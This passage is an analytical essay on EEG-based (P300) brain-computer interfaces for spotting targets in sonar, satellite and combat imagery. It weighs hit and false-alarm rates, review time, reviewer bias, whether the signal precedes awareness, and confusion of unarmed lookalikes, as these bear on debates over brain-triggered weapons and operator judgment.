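Barngrover's *A Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) for the Detection of Mine-Like Objects* describes a system that used brain responses to confirm software's detections. The software picked out possible mines in sonar pictures of the seabed, and viewers watched these candidates in a rapid stream. R&D World reports that six people viewed 3,400 small pictures for a fifth of a second each. In one version, the EEG score determined each picture's final label. In another, an additional program chose the label from several viewers' scores and 34 measurements of the image.

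The first version looks like Sharkey's level 3, since a human response has to support the software's choice. But the viewer never gives approval in the ordinary sense, whereas the operator in HRL's design for CT2WS approves by clicking. *Towards Multiclass Brain-Computer Interface for Joint Human-Computer Image Analysis* points out that the method also allows only two answers, target or non-target. A viewer who thinks "probably a rock, but worth checking" can't pass that on.

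Using a brain signal to trigger a weapon, as in Koecke's Mode B, remains hypothetical. Sajda and colleagues suggested a much milder use, in which software detects that an analyst has recognised a target and moves them on to the next image, because analysts sometimes keep studying an image after that point. This would deliberately cut their thinking short, but they could go back to the image later, whereas nobody can take back a shot. Anyone who holds the third view therefore has to consider whether someone can undo the action, as well as whether someone can refuse it.

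People who see the operator as a sensor could accept most of this. They might say that if the second look supplies the judgment, the brain signal never did, and the third view only adds a human judge to a human sensor. That seems right for the moment of the flash. But the difference matters less in practice, because people who hold either view would accept the same systems. Their main disagreement is with those who think a well-tested response could replace the second look.

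### An illustrative search

Suppose an analyst searches 10,000 images, 50 of which contain targets. The decoder has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. These numbers are invented, but both rates are better than the San Diego prototype's.

- Real targets flagged: 50 × 0.9 = 45
- False flags: 9,950 × 0.05 ≈ 498
- Total flags: about 543

Only one flag in twelve is right, compared with about one in four in the earlier example, where targets were eight times as common. A flag alone is therefore weak evidence when targets are this rare.

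Suppose the analyst reviews each flag for five seconds. The analyst could instead skip the EEG and inspect every image for two seconds.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Watch 10,000 images at ten a second | 17 minutes |
| Review 543 flags for five seconds each | 45 minutes |
| Total with EEG | 62 minutes |
| Inspect 10,000 images for two seconds each | 5 hours 33 minutes |

The review restores the analyst's judgment only over the images that the decoder flagged. It lets the analyst reject all 498 false flags, but it doesn't recover the five targets that the decoder missed, because the analyst never sees those images again.

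### The discarded images

The five missed targets are among about 9,457 unflagged images. Checking a random 500 would have less than a one-in-four chance of finding even one. Checking all of them would take more than five hours at two seconds each, nearly as long as searching without EEG.

The missed targets are also likely to be the best hidden. *Progress Toward Adaptive Integration and Optimization of Automated and Neural Processing Systems* (Ries, Gibson and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes a test in which 13 people viewed scenes from a war game at five a second. The targets were soldiers with guns. The researchers measured each soldier's visibility by the share of people who spotted that soldier, and decoder scores rose steadily with visibility. Soldiers who were distant, partly covered or in camouflage were harder to see, and these are the soldiers a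 military search most needs to find.

Sajda and colleagues found that the brain response weakens substantially as the target moves away from where the viewer is looking. At ten images a second, viewers have no time to move their eyes around a chip. Mathan and colleagues therefore recommend overlapping the chips so that a target at the edge of one is nearer the middle of another, though this means viewers have more chips to watch.

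A lower threshold would save some of these targets, but nobody knows in advance how low it has to be. In Columbia's missile-site test, Sajda and colleagues reported that EEG scores could remove about half of the false positives among the software's 40 choices without losing a real site. They found the threshold for this using the known answers. An analyst with a new image has no such answers, and a threshold that lost no targets on earlier images may still lose one.

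Still, analysts already leave many images unseen. Seffers reports that they can promptly review only a fraction of the imagery they receive. They also miss targets in the images they do search. At the 87% hit rate of Honeywell's analysts without EEG, a person would miss six or seven of the 50 targets in the example. Discarding would lose five, plus any that the reviewer wrongly rejected. Compared with current practice, discarding may be a reasonable tradeoff for a survey of missile sites.

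Sorting images by brain signal becomes more dangerous if people treat the unflagged images as empty. Someone looking for missile launchers may show no target response to a clinic, so the chip containing it goes unflagged. An officer who plans a strike from the flagged chips alone could miss the clinic, which should stop the strike. Sharkey warns that people tend to judge as though what they can see is all there is. A reviewer therefore needs to see the wider scene as well as the flagged chip, as the Columbia and CT2WS designs allowed.

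### Whether review takes too long

Noll's objection that review uses up the time saved is weak for analysts with hours to spare. Review takes almost three quarters of the 62 minutes in the example, yet the search is still more than five times as fast as inspecting everything. With San Diego's false alarm rate of 18%, the search would take about 2 hours 50 minutes, or half the time of a full inspection. It would stop saving time only if the false alarm rate reached about 38%.

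The result depends more on how fast a person can dismiss an empty image. If half a second were enough, inspecting all 10,000 images would take 83 minutes. The EEG would then save about 20 minutes, and calibration could use up much of that.

A sentry has less time for a second look, and Ries and colleagues tested one under more pressure, in a simulator for the commander of an armoured vehicle. The vehicle stopped at each junction on a city patrol, and the commander had to find a person with a gun. At half of the junctions, the commander searched by steering a camera around the scene. At the others, the commander watched a rapid stream of selected images, and the system then showed the three with the highest EEG scores for the commander to confirm. Between junctions, the commander watched for roadside bombs and answered certain radio calls.

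When the stream showed five images a second, 14 people took an average of 14 seconds to find the target, compared with 38 seconds using the camera. Accuracy was 85% with the stream and 80% with the camera, a difference that could be due to chance. At two images a second, five people took 27 seconds with the stream and 25 with the camera.

The faster result shows that a system can include a second look and still save time when seconds count. It is weaker evidence of the EEG's value. For their comparisons, the researchers did the selection intended for software, picking out the objects of interest, including the target, by hand. A standard program had tended to highlight the wrong parts of the scene. In an earlier test without EEG, the same 16 people were 99% accurate when they pressed a key in response to hand-picked images and 85% accurate when they used the camera. Much of the gain may therefore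 have come from the selection.

Extra duties can also make flags less reliable, which leaves more to review. When Ries and colleagues asked people to watch two streams at once, the decoder's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.80 to 0.69. An easy map task alongside a single stream didn't affect the decoder, but people did slightly worse on the map task.

A sentry watching distant ground can often wait a few seconds. A vehicle at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 70 metres in five seconds, which matters little if it is two kilometres away. If a gun has to fire within half a second, the operator has no time for a second look. On the third view, this lack of time is a reason not to connect the signal to the gun, and it doesn't make the operator's first response a decision.

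### Whether a flag sways the reviewer

A second look is worth less if the reviewer tends to agree with the flag. No known experiment has tested this with brain-signal flags, but researchers have studied a similar problem in breast-cancer screening, where radiologists also search many images for the few that show an abnormality.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists read X-rays from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, without knowing the proportion. The radiologists found 81% of the cancers and correctly cleared 67% of the healthy women. Other radiologists had found 61% and cleared 98% when they read the same X-rays during normal screening, where cancer is rare. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study's readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more inclined to see it. The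 comparison isn't perfect, because the original readers were different people and also knew about symptoms and past biopsies.

A stack of flagged images is enriched in the same way. In the example, targets make up 0.5% of all images but 8% of the flagged ones. With the error rates from normal screening, a reviewer of the 543 flagged images would confirm 27 real targets and about 10 false ones. With the error rates from the enriched list, the reviewer would confirm 36 real targets and about 160 false ones. Satellite images aren't X-rays, and 8% is far below half, so the real shift would probably be smaller, but it could still undo much of the benefit of reviewing.

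The same radiologists read the X-rays again six weeks later, this time with an AI system's verdicts on display. They now found 75% of the cancers and cleared 86% of the healthy women, which moved them towards the AI's own rates. They changed their verdict from suspicious to clear 168 times, and from clear to suspicious only six times. This is weak support for the fear that a flag makes people see a target, but it does suggest that a low score could lead a reviewer to dismiss a real one.

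*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* gives more support to that fear. In X-rays from 315 women with cancer and 861 without, readers were more likely to call a woman back if software had marked her X-ray, even when she was healthy. Bias may not explain all of this link, because the software and the reader could both have reacted to the same odd-looking patch.

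Reviewers of neural flags may be less independent than these radiologists. In the Columbia and Honeywell tests, people checked flags produced from their own brain signals, so they might have repeated the same mistake or trusted a flag as their own first impression. A second analyst would be more independent but cost more.

Changing the display can help. HRL's ranked grid showed the operator which images the decoder favoured most. Showing the images in random order without scores would hide this, though the reviewer would still know that the decoder had chosen every image. Mixing in 500 unflagged images would make it harder to guess which ones the decoder had flagged, and would cut the share of targets in the stack to about 4%. This would add 42 minutes to the example, but the search would still be about three times as fast as inspecting everything, and the analyst might catch some of the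 targets that the decoder had missed.

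## Whether the P300 comes before awareness

A second look would matter even more if the viewer's first response came before the viewer knew anything was there. Seffers writes that in DARPA's programme for image analysts, the brain sends its signal within 300 milliseconds, before the analyst consciously realises the image contains something interesting. That sentence is Seffers's own, and none of the programme manager's quotations in the article repeats the claim. DARPA makes a broader claim in its release on CT2WS, *Linking human brainwaves, improved sensors and cognitive algorithms to improve target detection*, describing the P300 as a response to things a person "may not be consciously aware" of. Koecke and Noll both rely on some version of the claim in their arguments against brain-triggered weapons.

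The claim that the P300 comes before awareness could mean that the brain responds to targets the viewer never becomes aware of, that the response begins shortly before the viewer becomes aware, or that a computer can use the response before the viewer has time to act, whatever the viewer is aware of by then. Large P300s without awareness seem to be rare. Whether the response begins before awareness depends on which theory of consciousness is right. Whether a computer can use the response before the viewer can act depends on how much EEG it collects first.

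The P300 also has an earlier part, the P3a, which is strongest towards the front of the head, and a later part, the P3b, which is strongest over the parietal scalp. *Why the P3b is still a plausible correlate of conscious access* (Naccache, Marti and colleagues, 2016) notes that the P3a occurs without conscious perception, even in unconscious patients. The dispute is about the P3b, the part that a target usually evokes in someone searching for it.

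### Targets that viewers miss

The attentional blink offers a test of whether the P300 comes before awareness, because viewers report some second targets and miss others that they had the same chance to see. In *Quick Minds Slowed Down*, missed second targets evoked no P300, but the first target evoked one whether or not the viewer reported the second.

The brain may still process a target extensively when the viewer misses it. *Perceptual Processing is Not Spared During the Attentional Blink* describes a 1998 experiment by Vogel, Luck and Shapiro, who measured the N400, a brain response that is sensitive to meaning. Having to report two targets reduced the N400 to the second by the same amount inside the blink period as outside it. Vogel and colleagues concluded that the brain had already recognised the item and that the blink affected only later processing. The newer paper disputes this.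 But if they were right, the brain can recognise a target that the viewer never reports, and the P300 isn't the sign that it has done so.

Masking gives a similar result with a single target. A mask is a pattern that appears just after a stimulus and makes it hard to see. In *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, the mask appeared 50 milliseconds after the target, close to the limit of visibility, so people saw the same target on some trials and missed it on others. Recordings from the two kinds of trial diverged only at around 300 milliseconds, when seen targets produced a larger positive voltage, the P3. No other difference was significant, but only nine people had enough trials of both kinds to compare, so the experiment could have missed a small early effect.

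These results come from averages over many trials, whereas a target detector has to work from a single trial. *Robust Single Trial Identification of Conscious Percepts Triggered by Sensory Events* reports that single-trial recordings at the time of the P300 also showed whether the person had consciously detected the stimulus, however striking or faint it was.

In earlier work cited by Marathe and colleagues, however, EEG sometimes classified an image correctly even though the viewer's button press was wrong. The viewer may still have been aware of the target, since people can notice something and then respond too late, hesitate or forget to press. Such cases also seem hard to exploit, because the San Diego team's decoder couldn't reliably find targets that viewers had failed to report.

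### Words flashed too briefly to see

The best evidence for an unconscious P300 comes from oddball tasks with invisible words. In one experiment, researchers flashed the word LEFT or RIGHT for a thousandth of a second, too briefly for people to detect it better than by guessing. One word appeared on 80% of trials and the other on 20%. The rare word still evoked a larger response than the common one. The difference also tended to be larger in people with lower detection scores, whereas one would expect the opposite if occasional glimpses of the words had caused it.

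Silverstein and colleagues reported a similar result in 2015, using hidden words, and identified the response as a P3b. Naccache and colleagues raise several objections:

- The experiment used only three scalp electrodes, all along the midline, which makes it hard to tell a P3b from a P3a.
- The effect looked little larger than the random fluctuations elsewhere in the recording.
- There were no visible words for comparison, so nobody can say how the hidden-word response compares with a normal P3b.
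- The researchers told people that hidden words were present and would affect their brains if they paid attention. People might have consciously noticed a faint feeling of surprise without seeing the word that caused it.

Naccache helped develop the theory that ties the P3b to awareness, so these critics had a position to defend. Their request for a comparison with visible stimuli is still reasonable, and an earlier experiment had already included one.

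In *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception*, Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard (2014) showed 18 people a field of short white lines. Some of the lines sometimes formed a square, and sometimes four lines turned red. The pattern lasted either 300 milliseconds, which made it easy to see, or 16 milliseconds, which made it invisible. In some blocks people had to watch for shapes, and in others for colours, so each pattern could be relevant to the task or irrelevant. The table shows the size of the P3b in microvolts, after subtracting the response to a random pattern.

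| | Square | Red lines |
|---|---|---|
| Seen and relevant | 7.72 | 8.28 |
| Seen but irrelevant | No significant P3b | 1.73 |
| Unseen but relevant | No significant P3b | 1.31 |
| Unseen and irrelevant | No significant P3b | No significant P3b |

The 1.31-microvolt response to unseen red lines is a small P3b without awareness, about a sixth the size of the response to red lines that people saw. Occasional glimpses probably don't explain it, because people would have needed to see the lines about one time in six to produce the whole average. After the recording, each person went through 30 more brief presentations of the red lines, with instructions to press even for a faint glimpse, and nobody in the final group pressed. Someone who saw the lines one time in six would have less than a 1% chance of never pressing.

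A response this small would be of little use for detecting targets. The Army decoder's area under the ROC curve was 0.97. If everything it measures shrank to a sixth while the noise stayed the same, the area would fall to about 0.62, assuming the scores follow bell curves. Guessing gives 0.5. The effect of the unseen red lines also appeared only after averaging up to 180 presentations per person, whereas an image search shows each picture once.

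*Breaching Subjects' Thoughts Privacy* describes a more practical test, in which ten people viewed familiar images for between 10 and 500 milliseconds. The briefest images produced no sign of a P300. But the researchers judged this by looking at the recordings, and they found a P300 only a little over half the time even for images that people could easily see. They would have missed a response as small as the one Pitts and colleagues measured.

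### Fast streams at the edge of awareness

Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2013), in *Subliminal Salience Search Illustrated*, studied a task much closer to image search. Fifteen students watched first names appear at about 7.5 a second and looked for a false name they were pretending was their own. Their real names also appeared, along with two other names that the researchers repeated just as often. Although nobody had asked the students to look for their real names, these evoked a clear P3, while the two repeated names didn't. The method identified every student's real name using data from three electrodes.

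In their explanation, the search is unconscious. Most names in the stream never reach awareness, but the brain has to compare each one with what the person is looking for, or it couldn't pick out the right one. When it finds a match, the search ends and attention strengthens that item, which usually enters awareness. The P3 appears at this point. The viewer still sets up the search deliberately by deciding what to look for. Bowman and colleagues list image triage among the possible uses.

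If that is right, "the brain detects it before you do" is a fair description of the comparison stage but not of the P300. A decoder that reads the P300 would respond to the few images that passed the comparison stage.

The weak point is how researchers decide what a viewer was aware of. Bowman and colleagues count an item as subliminal if the person can't report it when the stream ends, but people may see a picture for a moment and lose it when the next one arrives. *Breakthrough percepts of familiar faces* (Hajilou and Bowman, 2026) has the same problem. Fourteen students watched streams of 18 faces and looked for one particular stranger. Some streams contained one of the students' lecturers, and others contained a lecturer from another university. Between 453 and 553 milliseconds, the familiar lecturers evoked an average of 2.0 microvolts, compared with −0.4 for the unknown ones. The target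 face evoked a much larger response, peaking at 8.5 microvolts.

Each lecturer appeared 25 times. At the end, the students rated how often they had seen each face on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (a lot). Familiar lecturers averaged 2.4, which lies between "once or twice" and "few times", and unknown ones averaged 1.2. Hajilou and Bowman conclude that the familiar faces reached awareness. The ratings are also consistent with the students noticing a few of the appearances while their brains responded to many more. A memory test after 225 streams can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would stop the stream right after a high EEG score and ask the viewer what was there, leaving much less time to forget.

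There is better evidence that the response matches what viewers experience. *Transient Attention Gates Access Consciousness* describes RSVP experiments in which people mistakenly reported the item after the target. In those cases, the item they reported evoked a P3 and the target evoked almost none. The paper also cites work in which the size of the P3 varied much more with how strongly people experienced an item than with whether they identified it correctly. In an image search, the decoder can therefore flag the wrong picture even when its timing is perfect, because the viewer saw the target in the wrong place in the stream.

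### Seeing something without a P300

The link is much weaker in the other direction, from awareness to the P300. People can see something clearly without producing a P3b if it has nothing to do with their task.

Pitts and colleagues describe a series of experiments based on inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain view while concentrating on something else. People performed a demanding task while a shape appeared in the middle of the screen more than 200 times in about ten minutes. When asked afterwards, roughly half said they had never noticed it. Everyone then continued with the same task. The questions had drawn their attention to the shape, so they all saw it this time, but there was still no P3b. The P3b appeared only in a last phase, when the shape became part of the task.

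These are called no-report experiments because nobody has to say anything about the shape during the recording. If people report every target they see, the recordings mix the experience of seeing with the work of remembering, deciding and preparing an answer. No-report experiments address this problem. Cohen et al. (2024) write that numerous studies have found that the P3b disappears in such experiments.

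An undated conference abstract, *Two stages of processing for visual awareness*, found that video game players showed a P3b only when a prompt asked them to report what they had seen. It came 800 to 1,000 milliseconds after the stimulus but only 300 to 500 milliseconds after the prompt, so the P3b in this case seems tied to answering the question. Pressing a button isn't the cause, though, because *Effects of a Manual Response Requirement on Early and Late Correlates* found that a late positive response to sounds remained when people reported their awareness without using their hands.

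Critics have two good objections to these studies, one of which is about how researchers know what people saw. *Neural Correlates of Conscious Motion Perception* points out that people in one experiment filled in a questionnaire after 600 trials, so they had to generalise from memories of something that didn't matter to them.

The other objection is that people may see things less clearly when they don't have to report them. Chen, Cheng and Hsieh (2022), in *P3b Does Not Reflect Perceived Contrasts*, tested this with a version of a 2020 experiment by Cohen and colleagues. People viewed striped patterns at a contrast of 0.6 and afterwards adjusted a sample to match what they remembered. They chose 0.57 on average after a block in which they had to report the patterns, and 0.33 after a block in which they only had to count green rings. But when Chen and colleagues halved the real contrast and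 asked 20 people to report the patterns, the P3b stayed about the same size. A fainter appearance therefore doesn't seem to explain why the P3b disappears. The faint patterns were still easy to see, with 96% identified correctly, so the test is weaker evidence about things near the limit of visibility.

Recent work mostly supports the P300's link with the task. *Task Relevance Modulates Somatosensory Awareness Depending on Stimulus Intensity*, a 2025 study of touch, kept every stimulus near the detection threshold and varied only its relevance to the task. Irrelevant touches evoked no more P3b than touches that people received passively. Familiar faces are a partial exception, since Hajilou and Bowman's students responded to lecturers they weren't looking for. Apparently, things that matter to a person for other reasons can also evoke a late positive response.

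In an image search, viewers look for targets and have to report them, so any target they see is also relevant to their task. The P300 therefore works as a detector even if it isn't a marker of awareness. For the same reason, a weak response is no evidence that the viewer failed to see what was in the picture.

### When awareness begins

An EEG doesn't directly show when someone becomes aware of something. Researchers look for the earliest difference between EEG responses to things people notice and things they don't, but they disagree about what that difference means.

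The earliest difference between targets and other pictures comes well before the P300. In *Speed of Processing in the Human Visual System*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) showed 15 people photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked them to respond if the photograph contained an animal. Activity towards the front of the head began to differ between animal and non-animal photographs after about 150 milliseconds. Many writers took this as the time the brain needs to recognise an object.

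Johnson and Olshausen (2003), in *Timecourse of Neural Signatures of Object Recognition*, objected that animal photographs also differ from others in simpler ways, such as their textures and outlines. They found that a difference in brain signals at around 135 milliseconds depended on these image features. A later difference began between 150 and 300 milliseconds and shifted with people's reaction times, as a sign of recognition should. The earliest activity may therefore show only that two sets of pictures look different. A decoder could still learn to use this activity, but it would be sorting pictures by their visual features, with a human visual system as the first stage of processing.

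Differences related to awareness appear at about 200 milliseconds, as a negative voltage over the back of the head. Hense, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct electrophysiological correlates of low- and high-level visual consciousness*, studied this with 85 people who counted moving rectangles while lines forming a rough face appeared in the background. Everyone viewed the same display, but one group knew nothing about the lines and didn't notice them, another had heard about the lines and saw only lines, and a third had heard about the face and saw it.

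The EEG responses of people who noticed the lines differed from those of people who didn't from 190 milliseconds onwards. Those who saw a face also showed positive voltages over the parietal scalp from about 350 milliseconds, but at Pz, the electrode where the P3b is usually largest, the three groups didn't differ significantly. The groups may have differed in attention as well as awareness, because people who saw the face counted the rectangles less accurately than those who noticed nothing. This is less of a concern because Hense and colleagues found no sign that counting accuracy explained the EEG results.

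The meaning of these times depends on the theory. According to recurrent processing theory, signals passing back and forth within the visual areas are enough for an experience, so awareness begins with the early negative voltage, at about 200 milliseconds, and the P300 comes after awareness. According to global workspace theory, a person becomes aware of something only when the brain makes it widely available for memory, speech and action. On that theory, the early voltage is preconscious and the P3b marks the moment of awareness.

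Both theories have current supporters. *Towards a bridge between intracerebral and surface EEG signatures of conscious report* (2026) sets out the case for the P3b as a general marker of conscious access. *The performance of mind* (2026) argues that brain activity before about 300 milliseconds is unconscious, and that responses to seen and missed targets in the attentional blink begin to differ at around 270 milliseconds. Neither theory places a full P3b before awareness. On the workspace theory, the first few milliseconds of the P3b might come before the viewer is fully aware, since becoming conscious of something takes time.

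The name P300 adds to the confusion because it suggests that everything has happened by 300 milliseconds. *A concise overview of using the P300 component of the event-related potential* notes that the response typically occurs later, and that researchers still don't fully understand what it reflects. Seffers's "within 300 milliseconds" is closer to when the response starts than to when a computer could recognise it.

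### A response that builds towards a decision

Another account leaves out awareness and treats the P300 as a decision in progress. On this account, the brain adds up evidence about whether something is a target and commits to an answer when the total reaches a threshold. The voltage over the parietal scalp rises with the total.

O'Connell, Dockree and Kelly (2012) tested this in *A Supramodal Accumulation-to-Bound Signal That Determines Perceptual Decisions in Humans*. They used changes that emerged slowly, such as a gradually fading pattern, so that they could watch the brain signal grow. The voltage climbed faster before quick responses than before slow ones, but reached about the same height when people responded. The signal also appeared when people silently counted the changes without pressing anything. Twomey, Murphy and colleagues (2015) then argued in *The Classic P300 Encodes a Build-to-Threshold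 Decision Variable* that the P300 in ordinary oddball tasks behaves the same way.

This explains several results that are hard to account for if the P3b simply tracks awareness. A seen but irrelevant shape evokes no P3b because the viewer has nothing to decide about it. In the video game, the response comes only after the prompt because that is when the player starts deciding what to report. A half-hidden soldier produces a weaker and later average response because the evidence builds slowly, and at a different speed each time. The results for familiar faces fit less well, unless people can't help deciding whether they know someone.

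The account also changes what it means for a decoder to read a judgment. In the invented example below, the viewer decides that an image contains a target when the evidence reaches 12, but the decoder flags any image for which the evidence reaches 8.

| Image | Evidence per 100 ms | Highest total | Viewer's decision | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier in the open | 6 | 12, after 200 ms | Target | Flagged |
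| Soldier behind a wall | 3 | 12, after 400 ms | Target | Flagged |
| Man with a spade | 3 | 9, after 300 ms | Not a target | Flagged |

The man with the spade looks like a target at first. The evidence in the viewer's brain then stops building because the viewer notices the blade, and the viewer never decides that he is a target. The decoder uses that same evidence but flags him anyway, because its threshold was set lower than the viewer's. Real recordings are so noisy that a decoder can only roughly estimate the total evidence, but the same thing would happen on average. This could also explain why EEG is sometimes right when a button press is wrong. If the man had been holding a rifle, the decoder would have caught a target that the viewer had rejected.

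According to the older context-updating account, the P300 follows the judgment, so a decoder detects the judgment's after-effect and would miss the signal if the recording stopped early. If the P300 instead tracks the decision as it forms, as the accumulation account holds, stopping early would capture an unfinished decision. The difference matters most to anyone who wants to act on the signal as fast as possible.

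Even a finished decision of this kind settles only whether a picture shows what the operator was told to look for, such as a person with a gun.

### Whether the computer can get ahead of the finger

The Army experiment with armed figures lets us compare the brain response directly with the button press. Viewers also silently counted the targets and reported the total after each block, so they were plainly aware of most of them. Because the averaged P3 includes only targets that viewers caught and scenes that they correctly ignored, it can't show how their brains responded to targets they missed.

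Marathe and colleagues measured the P3 between 400 and 800 milliseconds after the picture appeared, because it was largest then. Targets evoked an average of 13.7 microvolts, compared with −0.4 for background scenes. The median button press came at 515 milliseconds, less than a third of the way through that period. When the researchers added people without weapons to the scenes, the median rose to 603 milliseconds. In a typical trial, then, the viewer had seen the target, decided and pressed the button while the P3 was still under way.

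The decoder used all the data from 0 to 1,000 milliseconds. The table shows how far ahead of the median press it could be if it used a shorter window, ignoring computation time. Negative numbers mean the press comes first.

| EEG used after the picture appears | Lead over the press, armed people only | Lead over the press, with unarmed people added |
|---|---|---|
| First 300 ms | 215 ms | 303 ms |
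| First 400 ms | 115 ms | 203 ms |
| First 800 ms | −285 ms | −197 ms |
| First 1,000 ms, as tested | −485 ms | −397 ms |

To identify a target a fifth of a second before someone looking for armed people in otherwise empty scenes could press a button, the decoder would have to stop reading the brain signal about 315 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The period in which the researchers measured the P3 began later, so the decoder would have to rely on earlier activity, which is more likely to reflect the picture's visual features. In this experiment, a decoder couldn't both read the full response and clearly beat the viewer's button press.

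Other tasks give a decoder slightly more time before the button press. Pitts and colleagues measured the P3b between 380 and 480 milliseconds, while the average presses for their two kinds of target came at 537 and 563. A decoder that stopped recording at 480 milliseconds could have been 57 to 83 milliseconds ahead of the average press. An implant might allow a shorter recording, but it couldn't make the brain produce the response any sooner.

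This hardly matters for image search, because the EEG only has to help show which picture the viewer reacted to, and the score can arrive a second late. A brain-triggered gun would have to respond quickly, and the tested decoder is too slow for that.

### Where this leaves the operator

"Preconscious" is still a reasonable word for a system that acts before the operator has thought about the target, even if the operator has seen it, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean that operators are usually unaware of what triggered the signal.

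This helps people who think that a decoded response is the operator's own judgment. They can say that the operator normally saw the target, and that the response was part of deciding what it was. But the speed of decoding, which makes their view interesting, also weakens it, because the less EEG a system waits for, the less of that decision the recording can include. If a decoder stopped at 200 milliseconds, there would be little reason to say it was reading a judgment.

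Noll and Koecke can no longer assume that an operator whose brain produces a P300 is unaware of the target, but most of their conclusion still holds. Their objection that a brain-triggered gun leaves no time to check or veto applies equally to an operator who is aware of the target, if the gun really is faster than a deliberate response. A lawyer reviewing such a weapon would have to ask which milliseconds of EEG it uses, because the lawyer couldn't tell from the name "P300". If it used only the first 200 or 300, it would be close to literally true to describe the operator as a sensor.

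For people who care mainly about the second look, the evidence matters because of the images that nobody looks at again. DARPA's description of CT2WS suggests that the cap can catch things the wearer didn't notice. But if missed targets evoke little or no P300, most of them will get low scores and be discarded.

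## Whether the response distinguishes lawful targets from lookalikes

Even when a viewer consciously sees what evoked a brain response, it can be the wrong thing to attack. The response might track whether the law permits an attack, whether the picture matches the viewer's instructions, or only whether something rare and roughly similar has appeared. In experiments so far, the response follows the instructions fairly well, but rare lookalikes also evoke it. No known experiment has asked viewers to look for lawful targets as such.

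Most instructions are much simpler. *Spectral Transfer Learning Using Information Geometry for a User-Independent Brain-Computer Interface* uses recordings from DARPA's CT2WS project, where the targets were short clips of a person or a vehicle in a natural setting. By that definition, flagging a shepherd is a correct detection. If DARPA defined targets the same way in its field tests, the 91% hit rate measures how well the system found people and vehicles of any kind.

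### Armed and unarmed people in one stream

The Army Research Laboratory's desert-town experiment, which Marathe and colleagues also published as *The effect of target and non-target similarity on neural classification performance* (2015), had two conditions. In the first, 17 viewers saw only empty scenes and armed people. The second was harder because the same viewers also saw unarmed people, whom they had to ignore. Unarmed people appeared as often as armed people, with about 14 empty scenes for each. The timings imply that each viewer saw about 100 armed and 100 unarmed people. The scenes were otherwise easy, because everyone stood near the centre of the picture and nobody was in a window or partly hidden by a building.

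The unarmed people made the viewers less accurate. The researchers measured this with d′, which combines hits and false alarms:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

Z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, so d′ is 0 for guessing and rises as people get better at telling targets from everything else. Median d′ fell from 4.25 to 3.49. For a viewer with equal rates of misses and false alarms, each rate would rise from about 1.7% to 4%. On average, viewers also missed more than twice as many armed people as before.

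On average, the brain responded more strongly to unarmed people than to empty scenes, and most strongly to armed people. Responses to armed and unarmed people were similar from about 200 to 400 milliseconds but differed from about 400 to 600 milliseconds. Marathe and colleagues suggest that the early part may reflect attention turning to anything unusual, and that the later part may reflect picking out targets or rejecting non-targets. A decoder that stopped at 400 milliseconds to save time would therefore miss the part of the response that best distinguishes a person with a rifle from a person without one.

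The decoder's results depended heavily on what it had to tell apart.

| Task for the decoder | Result |
|---|---|
| Armed people against empty scenes, with no unarmed people in the stream | Area under the ROC curve above 0.97 |
| Armed people against empty scenes, with unarmed people in the stream but left out of the scoring | No significant change |
| Armed people against unarmed people and empty scenes together | Significantly worse, with 38.8% of unarmed people misclassified as targets |

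The decoder trained on 80% of each viewer's recordings, which would include about 80 unarmed people labelled as non-targets. But the method of setting the threshold probably made the result worse, because it treated all non-targets alike. Only about one in 15 non-targets was an unarmed person, so the empty scenes largely determined the threshold. A designer could give unarmed people more weight so that the decoder mistakes fewer of them for targets, but it would then miss more of the armed people.

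As Marathe and colleagues discarded more of the images scored with low confidence, errors on armed people and empty scenes fell almost to zero, but errors on unarmed people stayed high. A confident flag shows only that the operator's brain response closely resembles the usual response to a target, and some unarmed people evoked such a response.

Handing uncertain images to a person helped more, but someone would have to label about 30% of all the images by hand to cut the share of unarmed people wrongly flagged to 20%. At one second each, this would add 60% to the total time. The 20% figure assumes that the person labelling the images never makes a mistake.

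These error rates would be a serious problem in a weapon. Suppose a camera picks out 1,000 people in a town, 50 of them armed, and the decoder flags 90% of the armed people and 38.8% of the others. It would flag 45 armed people and about 369 unarmed ones, so only about one flag in nine would be on an armed person. The decoder would probably flag fewer unarmed people in a busy street, because they would be a common sight and the P300 is smaller for things that appear often. The experiment more closely resembles open country, where a patrol might see one farmer in an hour.

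The instruction may also have affected the responses. The researchers told viewers to look for people with weapons, so viewers may have reacted first to any person and checked for a weapon afterwards. Marathe and colleagues think the responses might have been different if the instruction had mentioned only weapons. They also cite an experiment with simple shapes in which rare non-targets evoked much the same response as the common background. *Decoding P300 Variability Using Convolutional Neural Networks* says the factors that change the size and timing of the P300 include how similar targets are to the background, how often targets appear, and how much the viewer has to hold in memory. A decoder that rejects one kind of lookalike well can therefore do badly with another.

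### Mistakes in the viewers' own button presses

Supporters of brain-triggered systems can reply that people who decide consciously also shoot the wrong person. The same experiment offers some support for this, since viewers sometimes pressed the button for the wrong picture or failed to press it for an armed person. In an earlier Army test by Ries and colleagues, 12 people watched two images a second and pressed a key for soldiers with guns. Their accuracy averaged 86%, and the lowest individual score was 73%.

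Koecke gives error rates of 5% to 12% for this experiment. They most likely describe participants' button presses, because she cites them as evidence that participants' assessments can be wrong. They can't describe how the decoder handled unarmed people, because it misclassified 38.8% of them. The researchers plotted the button-press errors separately for each kind of picture but didn't state the percentages in their text.

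If that reading is right, the viewers' deliberate answers were much more accurate than the decoder's output. Even if viewers wrongly pressed the button for 12% of unarmed people, the decoder flagged about 39%, so in roughly a quarter of these cases or more, it flagged someone the viewer had correctly left alone. This is a problem for the view that a decoded response is the operator's own judgment, because the operator had made a judgment within about a second and the decoder got it wrong. The comparison is rough because it sets a median against an average, but the gap is large.

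The operator's skill also limits the decoder. Ries and colleagues found that people whose key presses were more accurate also tended to have more accurate decoders, with a correlation of 0.71. A better algorithm won't find the difference between a rifle and a spade in the EEG of an operator who can't tell them apart.

### Threats without a standard appearance

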